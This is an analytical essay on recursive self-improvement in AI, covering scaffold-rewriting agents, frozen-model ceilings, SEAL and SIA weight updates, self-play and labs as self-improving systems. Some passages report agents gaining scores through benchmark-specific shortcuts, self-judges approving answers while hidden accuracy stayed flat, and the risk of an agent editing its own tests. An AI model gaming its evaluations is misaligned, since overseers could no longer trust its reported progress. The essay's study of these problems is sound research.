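Separating Σ from *X* helps with the objection about prompts. An agent that thinks longer about one problem and then forgets everything has only changed *X*, and Ren and colleagues wouldn't count that as self-improvement. But an agent that saves a new tool or rewrites its standing instructions has changed something that will shape all its later work. Ren and colleagues also point out that text in a model's input acts somewhat like a temporary change to its weights, because the network stores intermediate results from earlier text and uses them to process later text. The prompt and the model are still distinct, but less sharply than the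 "no" case requires.

Their survey places full scaffold rewriting closest to recursive self-improvement of all the scaffold changes it covers. In their notation, one step of it is

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = I_{\Sigma_t}(\Sigma_t; S_t)$$

where *S* is the feedback from the agent's own runs. The scaffold appears twice on the right-hand side, once as the target and once as a subscript on the improver *I*, because the code being edited is also the code that does the editing. Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine set the strictest standard for the term, is one of the survey's authors. They still describe truly open-ended self-improvement as a grand challenge, and say that current systems work within objectives and safety rules that people designed.

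### Which part does the editing?

People who answer "no" are right that the system changes only its scaffold, never the model, but they are wrong if they treat the model alone as the improver. A model needs code around it to open files, run tests and keep a record of what failed earlier. In STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, the improver is a frozen model running inside code written in earlier rounds, so part of the improver does change. That part can matter a lot, as Zhang and colleagues found when they moved evolved editing code to a new task.

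The "yes" case also has a weakness, because in many scaffold experiments one model edits another model's scaffold. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite scaffolds for smaller models. One of these models had 0.8 billion parameters and worked on simulated household tasks. Its scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and ended up solving every task in the set used for tuning. By then the scaffold was a rule-based program that never called the small model. The agent got better, but it's hard to say that it improved itself, because an outside model had written a program that replaced the small model.

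In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the same frozen model does the tasks and rewrites the scaffold. The researchers turned the model's step-by-step reasoning off for the tasks and on for the rewriting. This keeps the model's ability on each step of a task constant, so better scores have to come from the scaffold. The system's outermost layer stays fixed to prevent unrestricted self-reference.

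So a system can improve itself with a frozen model if the "self" is the agent and the edited code takes part in later edits. AIDE²'s main run doesn't meet the second condition, and retraining its inner model wouldn't change that. The remaining argument for "no" is about how far such a system can improve.

### The frozen-model ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a paper from September 2026, give the most explicit version of that claim. They compare a coding agent to a craftsman whose hands never change but whose workshop does. Better tools let the same hands do more, though no rearrangement of the workshop makes the hands more dexterous. In symbols, the system is

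$$S = (W, C)$$

where *W* is the frozen weights and *C* is the scaffold, which the agent can rewrite. A function *V* scores the quality of any piece of work from 0 to 1. The best quality that the agent can reach with any scaffold the model is able to construct is $V^*(W)$.

They make two assumptions, which they label M1 and M2:

- **M1:** rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes that the agent is able to reach, with no change to the weights.
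- **M2:** there is a ceiling $V^*(W)$ that no such scaffold gets past.

The reason gains must shrink under a fixed ceiling is simple arithmetic. Let $V_0$ be the starting quality, *B* the ceiling, and $\eta_t$ the gain in round *t*. However many rounds there are, the gains can't add up to more than the room available:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

The gains have to fall toward zero, because if every round gained at least a fixed amount *c*, the total would pass the ceiling after $(B - V_0)/c$ rounds. For example, an agent that starts at 0.20 under a ceiling of 0.40 can gain 0.01 per round for at most 20 rounds.

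Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked this algebra in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but they admit that the proof is the easy part. Any score capped at 1 will level off, whether or not somebody retrains the model. The theorem doesn't apply to measures with no upper limit, such as transactions per second, although the researchers expect progress on those to flatten for other reasons. Only M2 is specific to frozen models, and in practice it matters only if the weights set a lower limit than a better model would.

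It seems plausible that frozen weights put a ceiling on how much a system can improve. From the same starting code, STOP improved with GPT-4 and got worse with GPT-3.5. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a similar result from Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. This worked better than more conventional methods with a strong model and worse with a medium one. Both results show that the weights affect how much a system gains from editing its scaffold, but neither shows where any ceiling lies.

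M2 doesn't apply when a scaffold can write to the weights, for instance by generating training data and running an update, because *W* is then no longer frozen. A scaffold can also be any computer program, which is why Ren and colleagues describe the space of possible strategies as limited in principle only by what is computable. A good enough program might hardly need the model, as with the 503-line scaffold for household tasks. M2 still holds in such cases because it covers only scaffolds that the model could construct. The relevant limit is then the model's ability to find and write good programs, which may be much higher than its ability to do the tasks directly. When a stronger model writes the scaffold, as it did for the household tasks, the stronger model's weights are the ones that matter.

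### Why progress can jump before the ceiling

Under M1, the best quality the agent's current scaffold allows can be far below $V^*(W)$, which leaves room to improve while the model stays frozen. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck on a test that passes and fails at random. The agent writes a small script that isolates the test and keeps the script for later rounds. It can then check fixes it previously had no way to verify, so it can make changes that were out of reach before.

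In an invented example, an agent's work starts at a quality of 0.20 under a scaffold that allows at most 0.40, and each round closes half of the remaining gap to that limit. After round 3, the agent builds a testing tool that raises the limit to 0.60.

| Round | Limit under the current scaffold | Quality after the round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
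| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.4875 | 0.1125 |

With a new tool, the agent gains more in round 4 than in any earlier round. The first three rounds suggested that it would level off at 0.40, which could be mistaken for the limit of the frozen model but was only the limit with the tools it had then. Without another new tool, the gains start halving again, to about 0.056 in round 5. If $V^*(W)$ were 0.70, further tools could raise the limit to at most 0.70.

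If the model is frozen, then on these assumptions progress must stop at some point, though it may be fast or uneven until then. Shrinking gains don't show that the model's own limit is near, because the agent may only be running out of improvements it can make with its present tools. It's hard to predict which actions will make more improvements possible. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that writing a test is ordinary work on existing code, but running it can have the same effect as acquiring a new tool. They have no principled way to separate the two kinds of action.

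### What the measurements show

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured whether gains shrink when coding agents revise their work, though they didn't measure M1 or M2. In one experiment, agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues from a public benchmark. The researchers tested two Claude models with three kinds of feedback and ran each combination five times per issue, for 1,650 runs in all. The average gain from one round to the next fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for Sonnet, the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for Haiku 4.5.

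This is the predicted shape, but the experiment's design could have produced it even if there were no ceiling. The loop stopped as soon as a task passed, so solved tasks counted as zeros in the later averages, and the remaining tasks were harder. The agents also revised their fixes inside a scaffold that never changed. The experiment provides no evidence about M1, the more interesting assumption.

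The same runs made it possible to check whether adding agents would raise the limit. Choosing the best answer from several agents reaches the best agent's limit sooner but doesn't exceed it. Voting can beat the best single agent if the agents' mistakes don't overlap too much. On each of 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the 30 agents failed, so a majority vote would have got those tasks wrong. All 30 agents ran on models from one company, and a more varied group might do better.

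The researchers also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of lines changed fell over the session. They found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. Each commit was about 0.86 times the size of the one before it in the older sessions, and about 0.77 times in the AI-assisted ones. People make their big changes first and polish afterwards, whether or not they use a frozen model. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of quality, since a one-line fix can be more valuable than a much larger change.

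Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would test M1, and say plainly that they haven't run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. No tools.
2. The ability to run tests.
3. The ability to search the code as well.
4. The ability to write new tools during a run and keep them.

The researchers would run every round on every task, including tasks already solved. For each scaffold, they would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. M1 predicts that this share rises when a scaffold extends what the model can do, and that only the tool-writing agent can start improving again after a plateau in the middle of a run. If the share is the same for all four scaffolds, none of them extends what the model can do.

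*Learning from Research* (2026), which bears on M1 indirectly, describes a system that evolves scaffolds using ideas from published papers. It was tested on 585 tasks with three runs each. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, 221 tasks improved and 57 got worse. The model had already solved 73.3% of the improved tasks in some of its runs with the original scaffold, so most of the benefit was greater reliability. It had failed the other 59 or so in all three runs. The new scaffolds may have let it solve tasks it couldn't solve before, but three failures don't prove that a task was out of reach. GPT-5.4-mini had already solved 66.0% of its improved tasks in some runs with the original scaffold.

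The number of attempts also matters when interpreting *HELIX* (2026), whose 65 scaffolds together solved 79 of 100 tasks, while the original scaffold solved 50. The original scaffold had one attempt at each task, while the 65 scaffolds had 65 between them. With 65 attempts, the original scaffold would probably have solved some of the extra 29 tasks too. The best single scaffold solved only 52 tasks, and 23 of the scaffolds solved none.

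Ding and colleagues tried to separate the sources of such gains. They gave the original scaffold as much computing as the evolved one used, and removed any shortcuts they could find that worked only on the benchmark. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, these shortcuts explained 54% of it on average and extra computing explained 14%, leaving about a third at most for improvements that might carry over to other work. On real programming tasks, most or all of the gain remained after accounting for both, in every case that had a gain. But in two of the programming cases where neither shortcuts nor computing explained any of the gain, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on tasks not used for tuning. I read this as weak support for M1, at least in programming, and as a good reason to discount large gains reported elsewhere.

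Evidence for a ceiling is just as indirect. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a scaffold search for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The original scaffold already solved 70.8%, and none of the ten candidates beat it. *Task-CoEvolve* concludes that stronger models leave little room for better scaffolds, but ten candidates is a small search, and 29% of the tasks were still unsolved. A better scaffold has also helped a model that started with a higher score. Philipp Schmid's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 on a scaffold for Kimi K3 and raised that model's result on Terminal-Bench from 69 of 89 tasks to 79.

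A loop can also stall for a reason that has little to do with the weights. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that when the model is fixed, the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far the system can improve. They are concerned that a change that fixes some failed tasks may break others that used to work, as happened with the 57 tasks on which Qwen got worse.

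Halving the size of a gain roughly quadruples the number of test runs needed to tell it from chance. In the invented example, the gain in round 3 is a quarter of the gain in round 1, so confirming it takes about 16 times as many runs. An agent limited to a fixed number of test runs could therefore become unable to confirm new improvements long before it runs out of improvements to make.

### The evaluator outside the system

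One can also accept that the agent is the self but object to calling its improvement recursive. On this view, a system that can't revise its own standard of success is carrying out someone else's improvement plan. People chose the test in all four systems, and the agents improved only as measured by that test.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) give the fullest basis for this objection in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers. They argue that every self-improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment, and that the quality of that substitute limits how far the loop can go. They rank the signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests and other results from running code, AI judges, and the model's own confidence. In their reading of the literature, stronger self-improvement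 goes with more reliable signals, though they present this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

In one experiment, researchers had models from three providers criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds without an outside signal. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. After a single outside check in the third round, the revisions began adding new information again.

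Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall into the first group, and AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine would too. *Hyperagents* comes closer to open-ended RSI because its agents rewrite the machinery of improvement, but its scoring stays fixed.

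Similarly, Schmid writes that a frozen model with an honest test and an environment it can edit "can climb on its own", but he calls the result self-improvement, not yet recursion. Recursion would require the system to make its own tests harder without learning to cheat on them. He says *Hyperagents* comes close to that standard but doesn't meet it. The standard is stricter than the definition near the top of his post, which requires only a lasting change that improves both the system's performance and its ability to make further improvements, and which an agent can meet even if someone else writes the tests.

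The older requirement seems the better use of the word. Whether an improver gets better at improving is a separate question from who decides what counts as better. Even the Gödel machine starts with a utility function that its designers supply. Moving the evaluator inside the system also creates a practical problem, which Schmid acknowledges. If an agent can edit its own test, a rising score is no longer evidence that the agent has improved. Observers would need a separate test that the agent couldn't edit, so there would still be an evaluator outside the system.

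The objection is right that self-improving systems depend on people, and they have for decades. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Today's systems use a benchmark to do this automatically, but people still choose the benchmark and have to notice when it stops being useful.

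This dependence also occurs when the weights change, so it gives no reason to prefer the model over the agent as the self. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks, with no human in the loop. Partway through, the system found that its internal score was reaching new highs while results on an external target stayed flat, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. The system changed its weights, but it could correct its own measure of progress only because it had a second measure that it didn't control.

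Researchers have started to let the evaluator change along with the agent. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) divides its search into epochs. The objective stays fixed within each epoch, so that scores remain comparable, but can change between epochs. On two coding benchmarks, agents that evolved alongside their evaluators did better than a comparison system without evolving evaluators. The method also worked on writing papers and proofs, where a fixed benchmark can't score the result directly. The coding gains are easier to trust because the researchers could check them against correct answers. For papers, someone still has to judge whether the evaluator's standards have improved or only changed.

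## Is a model that trains on its own output improving itself?

People usually object to calling a scaffold rewrite self-improvement because the model is no better afterwards. That objection doesn't apply to a system that also changes the model's weights, and such a system is no longer limited by what a frozen model can do. Several systems change the weights using training material that a model writes itself. But a system can change its weights without changing the part of it that makes the improvements.

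### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a language model writes a "self-edit", a piece of text that contains training data and sometimes training settings. A standard procedure then uses the self-edit to train the model. This is similar to how students often rewrite a lecture as notes and learn from the notes.

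SEAL consists of two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop tries out a self-edit:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads some material, such as a short factual passage.
2. It writes a self-edit, *SE*, based on the material.
3. A fixed procedure trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, which gives the copy new weights, θ′.
4. The copy answers questions about the material without being able to see it.

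In symbols, step 3 is

$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the text in the self-edit.

The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better self-edits. In the basic version, a self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the copy does better on the questions than the original did, and 0 otherwise. SEAL then fine-tunes the original model to write the self-edits that earned a reward, and discards the copies. The next round starts from a model that has been trained to write useful self-edits but hasn't been trained on the passages themselves. Each round needs new self-edits because a self-edit's usefulness depends on the weights of the model that trains on it.

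For the main experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They prompted the model to list implications of each passage. After two rounds with 50 passages each, they measured how many questions the model could answer from memory, both after training on a single passage and after training on 200 at once.

| Training material | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
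|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The most important comparison for self-improvement is between the model's own notes before and after reinforcement learning. The passages and setup are the same, so the difference of 7.3 points (2.8 with 200 passages) comes from better note-writing. SEAL therefore changes part of its improver, because the model gets better at producing the data it learns from. However, Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after the second round.

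Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, using an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each self-edit chose from ready-made tools, such as rotating or flipping the example grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. Without weight updates, the model solved none of the puzzles. A configuration designed by people solved all of them, but the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. They tested only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40.

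In normal use, a model that learns this way would have to keep its updates instead of discarding them. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by giving one model a series of passages and applying a self-edit for each. As the edits accumulated, the model got worse at questions about earlier passages. This is a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network has learned. The model didn't collapse completely, and SEAL's training didn't reward it for remembering. Still, a model can't keep improving for long if each update erases some of what it knew.

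### What the model in SEAL does not control

The model decides what to write in its self-edits. People decide nearly everything else, including the prompt, the fine-tuning procedure, the questions and correct answers, the reward, and the outer-loop algorithm. Schmid likewise concludes that, in general, when models train on their own output, that output feeds into a loop that stays fixed.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model make one of these decisions. Their version of SEAL, built on Qwen3-8B, writes its own templates, which specify what kind of training data to produce and several of the training settings. In one variant, the model could also see an archive of the best and worst templates so far. That variant peaked at 45.1% on SQuAD questions, while SEAL's best human-written template, which asks for several rewrites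 of the passage, reached 50.3%. These figures aren't comparable with SEAL's own, because Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training data. The model beat a weaker human template but not the best one, even though the archive started with SEAL's two best human templates, which gave it good examples to copy. Its templates also quickly became alike, and the archive may have made this worse.

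A model can design part of its own training, but in this experiment it did so slightly worse than people. Cheong and colleagues kept the training algorithm fixed and limited each test to a single update, so they didn't find out whether a model that chooses its own training gets better at choosing.

It is also unclear how much it matters that the model writes its own notes. Notes by GPT-4.1 worked almost as well as SEAL's with one passage, but with 200 passages they did worse than even the untrained model's notes. This might mean that a model learns more easily from its own phrasing, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a teacher model could write the self-edits for a separate student. The student's weights would change in much the same way, but no model would be training itself.

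### SIA: one model retrains another

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model changes an agent built on another. The agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the agent's first scaffold and then makes all the changes to both the scaffold and the weights. After each run, it reads the full log and either rewrites the scaffold or starts a round of reinforcement learning, for which it also picks the algorithm.

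In all three reported tasks, Sonnet began by changing the scaffold and switched to changing the weights when progress stalled. The tasks were to identify the criminal charge in Chinese court cases, to write fast code for a calculation used to predict protein structures, and to clean up noisy data on gene activity in single cells. Higher scores are better in each.

| Task | First scaffold | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes | Previous best |
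|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Fast code, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Gene data, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The contribution of each kind of change varied widely by task. Scaffold changes produced about 80% of the gain on gene data, 64% on criminal charges, and only 1% on fast code. Hebbar and colleagues report no run with weight changes alone, so we can't tell whether combining scaffold and weight changes beats training the model alone. *SIA* (2026), a commentary on the paper from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, adds that each result comes from a single run.

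Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold edit can reach. Their gene-data result supports this only weakly, because the improvement came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values. The trained model wrote those lines and the scaffold search never found them, but anyone could paste them into a scaffold. The fast-code result is better evidence, since the runtime fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds after training. But the scaffold search may have been poor on that task, because according to the commentary, an off-the-shelf coding agent, Claude Code, achieved a 1.5-fold speedup, compared with 1.14-fold for SIA's scaffold changes. The 70.1% accuracy on criminal charges also calls for caution, because it was measured on the same test cases that, according to Hebbar and colleagues, were used to score the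 model's programs during training.

Training changed gpt-oss-120b's weights, but the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the changes from first to last. gpt-oss-120b had no part in deciding how it would be changed. It influenced later rounds only through its attempts at the tasks, which were used for training and for Sonnet's analysis. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge that the part that chooses between scaffold and weight changes is frozen. They suggest training it across many tasks, which they say would create "a genuinely recursive structure".

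*Hyperagents* does the opposite, freezing the weights and letting the system rewrite its improver. If recursion means improving whatever produces the next improvement, *Hyperagents* fits the definition better than SIA does. Changing the weights therefore answers only the objection that the model never changes, and doesn't settle what counts as self-improvement.

### Practising and learning how to learn

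In self-play, a model makes up its own exercises, and training reinforces whatever worked. *SCOPE* (2026) uses three copies of one base model. A Challenger writes tasks based on documents, a Solver answers them, and a Judge writes the marking scheme and grades the answers. To avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard, SCOPE keeps only those on which the Solver's average score is between 0.2 and 0.8. Training changes the Challenger and the Solver, while the Judge stays frozen.

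Training on its own output can make a model better at solving problems, and can also make it better at writing problems that improve later training. Some self-play methods offer only the first gain. *Search Self-play* (2025) notes that several earlier systems train only the model that solves the problems and leave the one that writes them unchanged. Systems like SCOPE train both, so they can offer some of the second gain too, but they still don't change the training algorithm. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which describes another system with a problem-writer and a solver, says that people still have to design the prompts and that a model without an outside check can reinforce its own errors.

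Researchers disagree about whether training on self-generated data is recursive self-improvement (RSI). Liu and colleagues place self-play one stage before RSI, under "co-evolution" of an agent and its environment, because the Challenger's tasks are part of the environment in which the Solver learns. Chen, Wang and Qu call training on self-generated data the technical core of RSI "as currently practiced". Ren and colleagues include such training in their survey of self-improvement. However, they describe Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as a learning system and not a fully self-improving one, because its learning algorithm was fixed, and by that standard most self-play today is not fully self-improving either.

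*Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* lists AlphaGo as a closed loop that isn't RSI. The discussion under the post focused on AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A commenter who counts self-play as RSI argued that reaching superhuman ability this way is what people would expect of RSI and of little else. The ability is impressive and the loop does feed itself, but a player can become superhuman at Go without getting any better at designing ways to learn. The commenter also says that AlphaGo Zero eventually reached a plateau.

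Self-play with a trained problem-writer is best described as partly recursive, since only part of the improver changes. The evidence on whether its gains build on each other isn't encouraging. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study which found that self-play collapses unless developers control both what enters the training data and how the reward is tied to reality. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite a case in which a model's own judge approved more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed flat.

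Chen, Wang and Qu also describe "scientific amnesia" in commercial training. A company trains a model in repeated campaigns, and the model keeps what it learned, but no knowledge accumulates about how to run the next campaign better. The model improves without any improvement in the process that trains it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a loop with a fixed improver can still produce gains that build up over rounds and recur in repeated runs, and that many useful systems work this way.

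### Is a retrained model the same self?

Even if a model designs its own training, the weights after training differ from the weights before it. One can describe this as one model improving or as an old model producing a new one.

Updating a model in place seems to favour the first description, but the difference between updating a model and making a new one is partly in how the files are saved. A developer can overwrite the old weights or save the new ones next to them, and the new weights are the same either way. If the old version still exists, it is odd to say that it has become the new one. The problem is clearer in SEAL, which makes 15 copies of one model for each ARC puzzle used in training and trains each copy on a different self-edit. Every copy has an equal claim to be the original model, improved, but the copies can all differ from one another, so they can't all be the same model.

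The phrase "the weights change" is also ambiguous. SEAL and SIA both use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. Removing these numbers restores the original model. Someone who considers a prompt external to the model might say the same of these numbers, although they act inside the network's calculations in a way that a prompt does not.

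A new model built from scratch looks like a clear successor, because it keeps none of the old weights. But the same technique can be used to update an existing model or to train a new one. Zweiger and colleagues propose a version of SEAL that would write fresh training text for future models. That text might be just like a self-edit, and whether the model that wrote it had improved itself would depend only on which model trained on it.

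Another way to decide whether an updated model is still the same one is to look at what survives, such as the memories and goals from the forum discussion of "easy" and "hard" RSI. SEAL's forgetting problem shows that a model can lose knowledge even when its developer updates it in place. A model that has lost much of what it knew might have less in common with its earlier self than a newly built model trained on the same material. Continuity of weights and of memory can therefore lead to opposite answers, and the sources offer no agreed way to choose between them. Chen, Wang and Qu admit that their classification can't record that several improvements belong to one continuously developing system, and they know of no measurement that would.

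The early literature doesn't settle the question either. Ren and colleagues trace concrete self-improvement algorithms to a 1987 design by Schmidhuber, in which a system creates and tests modified "descendant versions of itself". That phrase describes the new versions both as the system's offspring and as the system itself.

Some claims about self-improvement depend on the answer. Lermen's narrow definition, for example, excludes training successors, while Willison's requires it, so Willison assumes that the new model is a different one.

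Predictions about the pace of progress don't depend on whether successive versions of a model count as one self. Progress can speed up if each version is better than the last at producing the next. Liu and colleagues describe a test of this on MetaRSI-v1, a system that updates data, scaffolds and models. Starting from the same point and with the same budget, a version with an updated improver gained 7.2 points in the second stage of the run, and a version without the update gained 4.9. Over five stages, the total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points. The updated improver was better, at least in this system, but the gains shrank from stage to stage in both versions.

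Claims about goals are harder to classify. The easy/hard post argues that self-modification avoids the risk of a successor with different goals. That would hold if "the same self" meant having the same goals, but then one would first have to check that the goals had survived. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended, even when it keeps most of the old weights, so the risk remains whether the result is called the same model or a successor.

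The claim about sharing improvements has a similar gap. The introspective/extrospective post predicts that the results of ordinary AI research will transfer easily between models and labs, while changes an AI makes to its own thinking might not transfer even to another copy. SEAL gives mixed evidence. Self-edits can become outdated as the model's weights change, which suggests they suit one version of the model. But GPT-4.1's notes helped Qwen a great deal, even though GPT-4.1 had no access to Qwen's weights.

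If each retrained model counts as a new self, no single model goes through the whole series of improvements. If anything improved itself, it would have to be something larger that lasts from one model to the next, such as the company that trains them.

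## Is the AI lab the system that improves itself?

On one view, the system that improves itself is the whole AI lab, which keeps the staff, code, data and procedures to produce the next model when it retires an old one. Staff use model *N* to help build model *N*+1. If *N*+1 is better at that kind of work, it helps more with *N*+2. The loop is closed because each gain improves the lab's ability to produce the next, even if no program edits itself, no model survives from one round to the next, and people do much of the work.

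Treating the whole lab as the system that improves itself also avoids the limits of the smaller units. An agent with a frozen model can't improve beyond what its weights allow, and a model that trains on its own output usually can't change the training method. A lab can replace the weights, the scaffold, the training method, the data and the tests. This doesn't require a new kind of AI, because labs already build models this way, though models now do more of the work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading lab will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI.

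### Earlier versions of the idea

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for the computer mouse, argued in the 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* that a person forms one system with their tools, language, methods and training. That system can become more capable while the person's brain stays the same. Engelbart wanted his research team to be the first users of the tools it built, so that each tool would help them build the next. He called this bootstrapping.

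He later divided an organisation's work into three activities. A is its ordinary business, B improves how it does A, and C improves how it does B. An AI lab's model can take part in all three. It does A work when it answers a customer, B work when it helps train a better model, and C work when it builds tools that speed up research on training.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one system or a whole economy would do the improving. Yudkowsky thought a single AI that could redesign its own thinking might outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected many parties to trade with and copy one another, speeding up the whole economy. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools all help improve each other, and asked whether investors should believe its plan to overtake everyone else. He named Engelbart's project as the nearest real example. Yudkowsky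 replied that the project was "insufficiently recursive", because the tools left human brains unchanged and brains did most of the hard thinking. This objection is weaker for today's labs, because their tools do some of the thinking.

Later writers continued to use both units. In Cunningham's collection of definitions, Paul Christiano (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration spread across "the broader economy or a large firm", thus grouping large firms with the economy.

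K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) comes closest to the whole-lab view. Drexler argued that developers can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as proposing designs, writing code, running experiments and testing results, one at a time. As the automated share approaches 100%, AI technology increasingly improves AI technology, without requiring an agent that modifies itself. The systems that do the research can stay separate from the systems they produce, and people can keep overseeing both. This is probably a fair description of work at present-day labs, except that much of it is not yet automated.

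### How one model reaches the next

The clearest published case is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a coding agent built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. The models propose programs, automated tests run and score them, and the best programs go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts. AlphaEvolve found, among other things, a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made one kernel, a small, heavily used routine in Gemini, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore sped up training for the same family of models it runs on.

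So the loop is closed, but this part of it is weak. A 23% speedup of the kernel saved only 1% overall, so the kernel must take up about a twentieth of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. If every generation of Gemini found a new 1% saving, halving the training time would take about 69 generations. Faster training also doesn't by itself make a model better, although a lab can use the saved time for more training or more experiments.

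AlphaEvolve affected later models in other ways too. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in an upcoming version of Google's AI chip, and cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Faster kernel optimisation may matter most in the long run, since it speeds up the search for further improvements. According to Google DeepMind, algorithms AlphaEvolve had optimised were running across critical parts of the company's infrastructure by May 2026.

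GPT-5.3-Codex influenced its final version mostly through the people who used it. OpenAI's researchers used early versions to debug the training run, track patterns during training, and build applications that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. Engineers used Codex to adapt the scaffold to the new model and find bugs in how the scaffold assembled the model's input. During testing, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple classifiers to estimate how often users were satisfied or had to clarify a request, ran them over all the session logs, and reported the results to a researcher.

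This help covers training, the scaffold and evaluation. In every system in the previous sections, there was at least one of these that the AI couldn't change. The phrase "instrumental in creating itself" shows that the feedback exists and that staff valued it, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much later or worse the model would have been without it. The claim for AlphaEvolve is much smaller but is quantified, at 1%.

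### Why Anthropic says both "started" and "not there yet"

In the newsletter *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) uses "prosaic" recursive self-improvement (RSI) to mean a compounding speedup in AI labs' productivity, and "maximalist" RSI to mean an AI system autonomously designing its own successor. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the evidence suggests that prosaic RSI has started at the company, mainly because its engineers now produce far more code, but he says the evidence isn't conclusive. He puts the chance of maximalist RSI by the end of 2028 at 60%.

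In the same month, Clark and Marina Favaro used RSI only in the maximalist sense in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Their reason is that Claude is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue than at pursuing them. They say it can often work out how to reach a given goal, and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. They expect that AI will come to do much of the development at Anthropic while people still set research directions and judge results. Full RSI would come later, if at all, and the supply of computing power would then determine its pace.

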